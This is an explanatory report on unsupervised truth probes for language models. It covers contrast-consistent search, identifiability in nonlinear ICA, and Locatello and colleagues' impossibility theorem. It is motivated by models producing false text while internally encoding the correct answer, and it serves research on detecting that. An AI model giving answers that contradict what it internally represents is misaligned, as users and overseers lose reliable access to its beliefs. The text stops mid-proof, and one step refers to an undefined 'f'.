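# The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and what it means for truth probes

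## What would it mean for a truth probe to be identifiable?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement and estimates from them whether the model treats the statement as true. AI safety researchers work on these probes because a model can produce false text even when its internal state contains the correct answer. Building a probe usually requires statements that people have already labelled true or false. Some researchers want to build probes without labels, which resembles the older problem in statistics and machine learning of recovering the hidden factors behind a data set from the data alone. Statisticians have worked out in some detail when that problem has a single answer, and they call the hidden factors identifiable when it does.

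### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. To study a statement, researchers commonly keep only the vector for its last token at a chosen layer, which we call h.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines linear probes as classifiers of the form Wh + b that predict features from a representation h. For a yes-or-no feature such as truth, W is a single list of weights w, the same length as h. The probe computes w·h + b and applies the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), to get a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies. Such a simple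 classifier can work only if the model stores the feature in a simple way. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models do this by representing concepts as directions in activation space, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not guarantee identifiability.

Training a truth probe with labels is routine. The standard procedure, described in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), is to fit the probe on 80% of a set of true and false statements and test it on the other 20%. The paper compares four kinds of probe, the simplest of which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model, and two linear methods, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, beat a small neural network.

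### Why train a probe without labels?

Labeling statements as true or false requires someone who knows the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that training on human text can teach a model common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it mistakes that raters miss. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues expect in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that this problem will grow as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable. One response is to train on easy statements with trustworthy labels and hope that the result carries over to hard ones, and the other is to use no labels.

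Even where people know the answers, a label records what the annotator believes, whereas the probe is meant to find what the model treats as true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. Suppose the annotators share a misconception and the model's activations carry the correct fact. Training then rewards the probe for reproducing the misconception, and its test score will be high because it is computed from the same annotators' labels. An unsupervised probe at least avoids assuming that the annotators' beliefs match the model's, which Schouten and Bloem (2025) count as its advantage in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

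### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the logical fact that a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs, each consisting of two versions of a text that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, producing activation vectors h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

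The two vectors differ for at least two reasons. One text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the second difference is likely to be much the larger. CCS therefore normalises the activations before training. It takes the average μ⁺ of all the "Yes" vectors and the average μ⁻ of all the "No" vectors, and subtracts each from its own group:

a⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and a⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

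This removes the constant offset that the final word adds. Most versions also rescale the vectors, a step that Burns and colleagues consider less essential. The probe then assigns each half of the pair a probability of being true:

p⁺ = σ(w·a⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·a⁻ + b)

Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

loss = [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]² + min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}²

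The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second measures confidence and is zero when at least one probability is 0 or 1. In the original version the second term was min{p⁺, p⁻}², which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues showed that, as a result, a probe with the same output for every text has the lowest loss at 0.4, though there is no good reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Their symmetric form, given above, treats the two values alike, and Schouten and Bloem use it too.

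Suppose each activation has two numbers, with h⁺ = (5.2, 1.9) and h⁻ = (−4.9, −0.5), and the group averages are μ⁺ = (5.0, 0.6) and μ⁻ = (−5.0, 0.6). Before normalisation, the pair differs by 10.1 in the first number, mostly because of the final word, and by 2.4 in the second. Subtracting the averages gives a⁺ = (0.2, 1.3) and a⁻ = (0.1, −1.1), so the first difference falls to 0.1 while the second stays at 2.4. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives scores of 1.5 and −1.0, which the sigmoid turns into p⁺ = 0.818 and p⁻ = 0.269. These sum to 1.087, so the consistency term is 0.087², or about 0.007. The smallest of the four candidates in the confidence term is 1 − p⁺ = 0.182, whose square is 0.033. Adding the two terms gives a loss of 0.041 for the pair.

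To answer the question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.77, above one half, so the answer is "Yes". Reversing the sign of w leaves the loss at exactly 0.041 but changes the answer to "No", so the loss can at best separate statements into two groups without determining which group is true.

Other pairs of probabilities show why the loss has two terms:

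| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.818 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.723 | 0.003 | 0.725 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe that outputs one half for everything is perfectly consistent but useless, and only the confidence term penalises it. When Schouten and Bloem removed this term and blocked the one-half solution by other means, accuracy fell to between 58% and 74% on five data sets where full CCS reached 87% or more. They attribute the drop to a second effect of the term, which is to pull w towards directions along which the activations vary a great deal. That is an inductive bias, an assumption built into the method that favours some solutions over others, and it has nothing to do with the logic of negation.

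### Latent factors and identifiability

The theory of hidden factors begins with a simple picture of where data come from:

x = f(z)

Here x is an observation, such as a photograph. The vector z holds the latent factors, which are hidden variables such as the position of an object and the direction of the light. The mixing function f turns these factors into the observation. An analyst sees many examples of x but never sees z and does not know f. In the basic version of the problem, f is invertible, so x retains all the information about the factors. Independent component analysis (ICA), the branch of statistics that studies this problem, usually also assumes that the factors are statistically independent.

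Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition. A statistical model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of the parameters θ. The model is identifiable if equal distributions imply equal parameters:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

They illustrate identifiability with a coin. If the parameter θ is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. An observer who sees only heads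 and tails can't tell the two settings apart.

For x = f(z), the parameters are the mixing function f and the distribution of the factors z. The data need not determine both exactly, because some differences don't matter. Temperature and humidity explain a weather record equally well whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and whichever factor is listed first. Theorists therefore specify a class of changes that the data may leave open. Suppose two explanations, with mixing functions f and f′, produce the same distribution of observations. The map g = f′⁻¹∘f converts the first explanation's factors into the second's. The factors are identified up to the chosen class if g belongs to that class for every such pair of explanations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that proving identifiability up to a smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions.

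Most results in nonlinear ICA aim to identify the latent factors up to two kinds of change: reordering the factors and applying an invertible function to each one separately. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that the disentanglement literature calls this target permutation-identifiability. The word "disentanglement" has been used more loosely, and Hyvärinen and colleagues call it vague. In the strict sense, a representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on exactly one latent factor. For example, if the factors are temperature and humidity, a representation that gives temperature in Fahrenheit and humidity on a logarithmic scale is disentangled, but one that gives their sum and difference is not, even though it contains the same information and anyone who knew how the two were combined could recover them.

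Identifiability is a property of the model and its assumptions, not of the method used to fit it. A method may happen to produce a disentangled representation when the factors are not identifiable, but no one could tell from the data that it had. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a flexible generative model trained in such a case can match the distribution of the observations while its hidden variables mean very little. This is normal when the mixing function is unrestricted, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) recounts.

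### The same picture for truth probes

To apply the definition to truth probes, let x be the activations. The latent factors are whatever varies between statements and affects the activations, such as the topic, the sentiment, the final word, or an opinion that the text attributes to somebody. If the model has a truth variable, meaning an internal quantity by which it distinguishes what it treats as true from what it treats as false, that is also a latent factor. The mixing function is the whole process that turns these factors into the activation vector. This correspondence is this report's inference from the two literatures. Farquhar and colleagues come close to it when they call their result about CCS analogous to the finding that disentangled representations seemingly cannot be identified without supervision.

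A truth probe is identifiable, under stated assumptions, if every explanation that fits the distribution of activations and satisfies those assumptions sorts the statements into the same two groups. The main assumption in CCS is that the truth variable takes opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair. The definition also presupposes that the model represents truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model that can evaluate the truth of the input and actually does so while processing it.

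A probe can go wrong for reasons unrelated to identifiability, and those failures need different remedies. One possible reason is too little data, which can be fixed by collecting more. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by training CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, with 32 random draws at each size. Accuracy rose with more pairs, although a single pair sometimes sufficed. Theorists study how much data is enough separately from identifiability. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies sample size and takes it as known that infinitely many solutions exist without additional structure.

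The optimiser, which searches for good values of w and b, may also stop at a poor solution, but this failure shows up in the loss, which can be computed without labels. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. If one run ends at 0.20 and another at 0.02, the first has clearly failed. More searching will not settle which run is right, however, if both end at 0.02 and classify the statements differently. A spread of accuracies across starting points could therefore come from failed searches or from different solutions with equally low loss. Schouten and Bloem saw such a spread on several data sets, replaced the search with a formula that gives the solution directly, and traced the unreliable cases to data sets that do not isolate a single contrasting feature.

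When a model is not identifiable, the runs can disagree even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. A billion tosses of the simulated coin would fix the ratio μ/σ to several decimal places but leave μ as unknown as before. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) likewise states that a model that is not identifiable does not learn the true latent factors even in the limit of infinite data. A further assumption or a different kind of data does help.

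Identifying a truth probe requires two things, which is again an inference from the definitions above. First, the factors must be separable, so that some coordinate tracks the truth variable and nothing else. Second, something must mark that coordinate as truth. ICA treats the order of the factors as unimportant, and for many uses it is, because an engineer who has separated four mixed signals can inspect them and recognise each one. But someone who has separated a model's activations into a thousand unnamed coordinates still has to find out which of them, if any, is the truth variable, without relying on the human judgements that the method was meant to avoid.

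## Why can hidden factors not be recovered from the data alone?

The mixing function, which turns the latent factors into the observed data, mostly determines whether an analyst can separate those factors. If the function is linear, statistical independence between the factors is nearly always enough to recover them, but if it may be any invertible function, independence is never enough, however much data there is.

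### Linear mixing

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. The mixing function then multiplies the voices z by a matrix of weights A to give the recordings x = Az. Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) describes ICA as the search for a linear transformation of the recordings that makes the components as independent as possible.

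The analyst can start with a routine step called whitening, which combines and rescales the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. If the voices also have variance one, which is only a choice of units, the remaining mixing is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The analyst can then recover the voices only if the data determine the angle of that rotation.

They do not if the factors follow normal distributions, also called Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, and turning a round cloud makes no visible difference. For n such factors the density is

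p(z) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2)

The density of independent standard Gaussian factors z depends only on ‖z‖, the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. Hyvärinen and colleagues make the same point by counting equations and unknowns. Once the mean is known, the variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution. Ten variables have only 55 of these variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 entries of the mixing matrix A.

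Other distributions do reveal the angle. If two independent factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond whose corners lie 1.41 from the centre. The two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. When the first is close to 1.41, the second must be close to 0, and when the first is 0, the second can be anywhere from −1.41 to 1.41. The analyst can rotate the points until this dependence disappears, which happens only when the sides of the square line up with the axes. Quarter turns and reflections keep the sides lined up, so the order and signs of the factors remain unknown. So does their scale, because doubling a factor and halving its column of weights produces the same recordings.

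ICA programs often search for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain why this works. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations are the ones that contain a single factor.

The proof of identifiability uses the logarithm of the density. Suppose the components of z are independent, and so are those of x = Az, where A is a rotation. Then log p(x) is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives, such as ∂² log p/∂x₁∂x₂, are all zero. In terms of the factors, this means that A D Aᵀ must be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of log p₁(z₁), log p₂(z₂) and so on. For non-Gaussian factors, there is always a point at which the entries of D all differ, so A can only reorder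 the factors and change their signs. For Gaussian factors, log p is quadratic and its second derivative is constant, so D is a multiple of the identity matrix and A D Aᵀ is diagonal for every rotation A.

One Gaussian factor doesn't prevent recovery, because its constant can still differ from the other entries. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) repeats the usual result that linear ICA identifies the factors up to order and scale if A is invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian. The mathematicians Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s.

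Linearity is a strong enough assumption that the factors need not be fully independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that A is still identifiable up to order and scale when the factors are only pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one factor does not change the expected value of another. The proof excludes some exceptional distributions.

### Arbitrary mixing functions

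Images depend nonlinearly on factors such as an object's position and the direction of the light, so researchers who study images have to allow nonlinear mixing functions. They then can't distinguish a factor from an invertible function of it, because if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so are z₁³ and exp(z₂). Theorists accept that ambiguity. A more serious problem is that two different mixtures of z₁ and z₂ can also be independent of each other.

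Darmois published a method for constructing such mixtures in 1952. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) extended it to families of solutions and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Later papers usually cite the 1999 journal version.

With two observed variables, the recipe has two steps:

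1. Replace x₁ by y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of all observations whose first coordinate is no larger than x₁. This is the distribution function of x₁, and y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ by y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), which is the same kind of share but computed only among observations that have the same x₁.

Among observations with the same x₁, y₂ is each observation's rank by x₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, so y₂ is uniformly distributed. This distribution is the same for every value of x₁, so knowing x₁ gives no information about y₂, and y₁ and y₂ are independent. With a third variable, the analyst would next rank x₃ among observations with the same x₁ and x₂, and so on for further variables.

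For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the observations are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. The factors z = (0.2, 0.6) produce x = (0.8, 0.6). The probability that the sum of two such factors is at most 0.8 is 0.8²/2, so y₁ = 0.32. Among observations with a sum of 0.8, z₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.8, and three quarters of them have z₂ below 0.6, so y₂ = 0.75. If z₁ rises to 0.3 and z₂ stays the same, the recipe gives y = (0.405, 0.667). Both components change although only one factor did, because the recipe treats the sum of the two factors as if it were a factor.

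Starting from x₂ instead of x₁ gives y = (0.6, 0.2) for the original point, which is the true pair of factors in reverse order. Both answers consist of independent, uniform components and reproduce the data exactly. An analyst has no reason to prefer either answer without knowing that the mixing was linear. With that knowledge, the analyst could reject the wrong answer because it requires the curved mixing function x₁ = √(2y₁), x₂ = y₂√(2y₁) wherever the sum is below 1.

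Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the analyst can choose much more than the order of the variables. The analyst can first compute any new variable h(x₁, x₂) and start the recipe from that, so almost any quantity computed from the data could pass as an independent component. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because once the components are uniform, applying a further function to each one can give it any distribution, including that of the true factors.

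### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the result aimed at disentanglement. Let z have d > 1 coordinates, and let its density be a product with one term for each coordinate:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ p(z_d)

By Theorem 1, there are then infinitely many invertible functions g, each mapping the set of possible values of z onto itself, that satisfy both of these conditions:

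- ∂gᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point u, which means that every new factor depends on every old one.
- P(g(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every possible value u, which means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

Locatello and colleagues call factors related in this way "completely entangled." The function g is a conversion map, as that term is used in the definition of identifiability.

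Suppose the data come from x = f(z). Define new factors ẑ = g(z) and a new mixing function f̂ = f∘g⁻¹, which converts ẑ back into z and then applies f. This gives the same x, so the two explanations predict identical data. Now suppose a method produces a representation in which each coordinate depends on exactly one of the original factors, and therefore on all of the new ones. If the data had come from ẑ and f̂ instead, the method would have received the same data and returned the same representation, which would have been wrong. The argument also holds for noisy observations, because each image has the same probability under both explanations.

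The proof builds g explicitly:

1. Replace each factor by uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is its distribution function. The uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uᵢ by tᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The tᵢ are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by a rotation or reflection matrix A that has no zero entries, giving t′ = At. Because a cloud of independent standard Gaussians is round, t′ has the same distribution as t.
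4. Map back with gᵢ(z) = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(t′ᵢ)), which gives each coordinate the distribution that the original factor had.

Only the multiplication by A combines the factors, since everything else acts on one coordinate at a time. The chain rule gives

∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · [pⱼ(zⱼ)/φ(tⱼ)] · [φ(t′ᵢ)/pᵢ(gᵢ(z))]

where φ is the standard normal density. The two ratios in brackets are positive, so the derivative is non-zero whenever Aᵢⱼ is.

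It remains to show that infinitely many suitable matrices exist. Locatello and colleagues choose any number α between 0 and 0.5 and form a vector v of length one, with v₁ = √α and the remaining entries all equal. They then set A = I − 2vvᵀ, a reflection. With two factors and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Each α gives a different matrix. (The published proof gives the off-diagonal entries as −vᵢvⱼ instead of −2vᵢvⱼ, a slip that does not affect the argument, because all that matters is that they are not zero.)

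If the factors are already Gaussian, the conversions before and after the rotation cancel, apart from changes of mean and scale. For standard Gaussians, g is the rotation matrix A. If f is linear, f̂ = f∘g⁻¹ is then also linear, so linear ICA cannot exclude it. With non-Gaussian factors, g is nonlinear, which makes f̂ nonlinear too, and the assumption of linear mixing rules it out.

Locatello and colleagues say the theorem may not surprise readers who know the ICA or causality literature, where it is well known that infinitely many generative models can match one distribution of observations. They describe the explicit construction of completely entangled factors as the main novelty. Hyvärinen and colleagues call it a slight variation on Darmois's argument, but Darmois's construction starts from the observations and builds some set of independent components, whereas Theorem 1 starts from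 any solution, including the true one, and produces alternatives to it.

The theorem was still relevant to the methods in use at the time. Most of these were variants of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Researchers had added penalties to the training loss, many of which pushed those numbers towards statistical independence. Such a penalty cannot distinguish z from ẑ, because their coordinates are equally independent.

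### A worked example with two uniform factors

Consider images of a disc whose horizontal position and brightness vary independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1. For uniform factors Fᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢ, so the conversion to ranks changes nothing. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

t′₁ = 0.707(t₁ − t₂) and t′₂ = 0.707(t₁ + t₂)

Four images show the effect:

| Position and brightness | As Gaussians | After rotation | New factors |
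|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Moving the disc from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing its brightness raises both new factors from 0.50 to 0.82. Conversely, raising only the first new factor from 0.50 to 0.82 moves the disc to about 0.74 and dims it to about 0.26.

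The new factors still fill the unit square as evenly as the old ones. As a check, if they are independent and uniform, both should exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time. Both exceed 0.5 when t₁ is larger than both t₂ and −t₂. In terms of the original factors, this means the position is greater than both the brightness and one minus the brightness. These conditions describe the right-hand triangle formed by the square's two diagonals, which has an area of one quarter.

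Converting the uniform factors to Gaussians before rotating them hides the rotation. The Gaussian cloud is round, so rotating it doesn't change its shape, and converting back restores the square. Rotating the uniform factors directly would have produced the diamond from the linear case, which would have revealed the rotation.

An analyst who has only the images can therefore fully describe them in two ways. Each image can be described by its position and brightness, or by two numbers that each affect both. Any given image has the same probability under both descriptions.

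### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 requires at least two factors. A single factor has nothing to mix with, so the only ambiguity left is a harmless change of its values.

The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, so they must vary continuously. The distribution function of a factor that takes only the values "yes" and "no" has jumps, so its ranks are not uniform and the proof fails at its first step. The theorem therefore does not settle whether such factors are identifiable.

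Locatello and colleagues state the theorem only for independent factors but expect a similar result for dependent ones. Darmois's recipe gives good reason to agree because, as Gresele and colleagues note, it yields independent components even when the true factors are dependent. They conclude that no assumption about the overall distribution of the factors is enough by itself to make them recoverable. Khemakhem and colleagues likewise argue that earlier deep models are not identifiable because their factor distributions do not depend on any other variable. Later methods restore identifiability by letting the distribution change with an observed side variable.

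Even unlimited data would not reveal the hidden factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as classifying each example by its nearest labelled neighbours reaches the right answer with unlimited data. The constructions assume, however, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that a time series can usefully break this assumption, because its factors must then be independent of each other across time lags as well as at each moment.

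The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, with no restriction on the mixing function, so it does not show that disentanglement fails on every real data set. Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. In the disc example, the rival account requires a mixing function that converts two numbers to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back before drawing the disc. A method that favoured simpler mixing functions might well recover position and brightness.

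### Why both the method and the data need assumptions

A preference for some solutions over others is an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs an inductive bias on the method and a matching one on the data. The method needs one because many solutions fit the data equally well and it has to return one of them. Without a preference, the choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training.

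A preference in the method makes its answer more predictable, but not necessarily correct. Two sets of images can have identical distributions even if position and brightness generated the first and the rotated factors generated the second. A method with a strong preference for position and brightness returns them for both sets, so it is wrong about the second. The method succeeds only if its preference fits the process that generated the data, so recovering the factors also requires an assumption about the data.

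Linear ICA uses only linear transformations, and it is guaranteed to recover the hidden factors only if the data are linear mixtures of them and at most one factor is Gaussian. If the mixing is nonlinear, linear ICA will still return components, but the guarantee that they correspond to the factors no longer applies.

Several researchers have looked for weaker restrictions on the mixing function that would still rule out the rival solutions. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, that his 1999 article with Pajunen already proposed an identifiable version of nonlinear ICA by strongly restricting the nonlinearity. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which may bend space but preserve the angles between crossing curves.

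Gresele and colleagues propose a broader condition. The vector ∂f/∂zᵢ gives the effect on the observation of a small change in factor i, and they require the vectors for different factors to be at right angles. In the room with the microphones, this corresponds to assuming that nobody has fine-tuned the speakers' positions to each other or to the recording equipment. The condition excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, but excluding them does not prove that the factors are identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* takes up the same idea because many data sets have no side variable to use instead.

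A restriction can also sound reasonable but exclude nothing. Gresele and colleagues tested a criterion from causal inference that requires how much the mixing function stretches space to be unrelated to the density of the factors. Uniformly distributed factors always meet this criterion because their density is the same everywhere. Darmois's recipe always produces uniform components, so the criterion does not rule out its wrong answers.

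## Does the impossibility carry over to truth probes?

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not apply directly to truth probes. It covers continuous, independent factors combined by any mixing function, whereas a truth probe is a simple function meant to detect a single yes-or-no variable. But a similar ambiguity arises for yes-or-no factors, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss has its own ambiguity.

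### How probing departs from the theorem

In the simplest picture, truth takes only two values, and the theorem's proof does not cover that case. The conclusion can't hold there either, because two yes-or-no factors have only four combinations of values. Those can be relabeled in just 24 ways, so there is no infinite family of alternatives. A model might instead store a continuous degree of confidence, but other factors, such as the presence of the word "not", would still take two values.

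The theorem also assumes independent factors, while truth is usually correlated with other things, such as what most people believe. But a similar result probably holds for dependent factors, so this difference probably doesn't exempt truth probes.

A truth probe needs to find only one factor, whereas a disentangled representation must separate them all. For continuous factors, finding one is no easier than separating them all, because every factor in the rival explanation depends on every original factor. But a probe only has to sort statements into two groups, so its score could depend on other factors as long as they never changed which side of the threshold a statement falls on.

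The restriction to linear probes matters most. The theorem allows a rival factor to be an arbitrarily complicated function of the observations, but a linear probe can find only factors that can be read from a weighted sum of the activations. It therefore can't return a rival in place of truth unless the rival can be read that way. The theorem doesn't address which rivals can be read that way from a trained model's activations, which is an empirical question.

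### Truth and negation

This report's own example below shows the ambiguity that remains when each factor has two values. Let T be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let F be 1 if the statement is negated and 0 if it is not. Their exclusive or, T xor F, is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. Here it has an ordinary meaning, the truth value of the claim with any "not" removed.

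| Statement | T | F | T xor F | Share if T is fair | Share if 60% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Paris is in Spain. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 20% |
| Paris is not in France. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Paris is not in Spain. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 30% |

Suppose first that T and F are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data. Replacing T with T xor F leaves the value unchanged for un-negated statements and swaps 0 and 1 for negated ones. The four combinations are still equally common, so (T xor F, F) has the same distribution as (T, F).

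If the activations are x = f(T, F), they are also x = f̂(T xor F, F), where f̂ recovers T by taking the exclusive or of its two inputs, then applies f to T and F. An analyst who knows only that two fair, independent factors produced the activations can't tell which description is right. Knowing which statements contain "not" doesn't help, because T and T xor F are each 1 for half of the negated statements and half of the others. Of the 24 possible relabellings, eight only swap the factors or exchange 0 and 1. The other sixteen replace one of the factors with T xor F or its opposite.

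The argument extends to any number of other factors. If T is fair and independent of them, and k is any yes-or-no function of them, then T xor k is also fair and independent of them. T xor k turns T over whenever k is 1, and a fair coin stays fair if the rule for turning it over ignores how it landed. With one other yes-or-no factor, F, there are four possible rules: never turn the coin over, always turn it over, turn it over when F is 1, or turn it over when F is 0. With three such factors, there are 256 rules.

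### What a base rate can do

Suppose that 60% of the statements are true, while F is still fair and independent of T. T xor F is then 1 for 50% of the statements, and it depends on F: it is 1 for 60% of the un-negated statements and 40% of the negated ones. An analyst who knows the base rate, or knows that truth is independent of negation, can therefore reject the substitution. In a sample of 1,000 statements, the standard error of the overall percentage is about 1.6 points, so the difference between 50% and 60% is easy to detect. Knowing the base rate also determines the sign, because reversing T would label 40% of the statements true.

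Only the base rate of truth itself gives this protection. If half the statements are true, T xor F holds for half of them and is independent of F, however rare negation is. A base rate also can't distinguish truth from an unrelated feature if each applies to 60% of the statements.

The independence assumption can also mislead. Suppose someone collects claims of which 60% are true and then negates a random half of them. The truth of the original claim, T xor F, now has a 60% base rate and is independent of F. The truth of the final statement, T, is 1 for 60% of the un-negated statements and 40% of the negated ones, so it depends on F and has a base rate of 50%. An analyst who assumed that truth was independent of negation would mistake T xor F for T.

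Researchers often remove the base rate from their data by balancing the labels. Burns and colleagues did this, and Farquhar and colleagues did it with stated exceptions. Balancing makes accuracy easy to interpret, because guessing scores 50%, but it also leaves no way to detect the substitution.

CCS would not have used the base rate anyway, since its loss has no term for the share of questions the probe answers "Yes". Uneven data can even harm CCS, because if most correct answers are "Yes", the average "Yes" activation contains much of the truth signal, and normalisation subtracts that average. Suppose truth shifts each activation by +t or −t, and "Yes" is correct for a share π of the questions. By this report's calculation, truth then contributes a variance of 4π(1 − π)t² after normalisation. This is t² when π is 50%, 0.96t² at 60%, 0.04t² at 99% and zero at 100%.

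Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised methods on sequences of computer commands, using training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Performance was poor with the balanced set and often fell further with the uneven ones. They did not test whether normalisation was the cause.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

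Burns and colleagues built CCS on the premise that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that undermine this argument for the CCS loss.

**Theorem 1.** Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its answer to each question is h(q).

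The proof is to substitute the two values into the loss. They sum to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The averaged probability of "Yes" is [h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))]/2, which equals h(q).

For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe outputs "Yes". "Is ice cold?" has 9, so it outputs "No". The loss is zero for both questions.

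A real probe passes its score through a sigmoid, so it never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The next theorem covers intermediate values, using the symmetric form of the loss.

**Theorem 2.** Let p be any probe, and let g be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. There is a probe p′ with the same loss as p whose answer to each question q is g(q).

To construct p′, keep the outputs of p wherever f and g agree. Wherever they disagree, replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻. Three things then follow for each question where the outputs change:

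- The quantity inside the consistency term becomes (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1), which has the same square as before.
- The replacement only reorders the four numbers in the confidence term, so the smallest of them stays the same.
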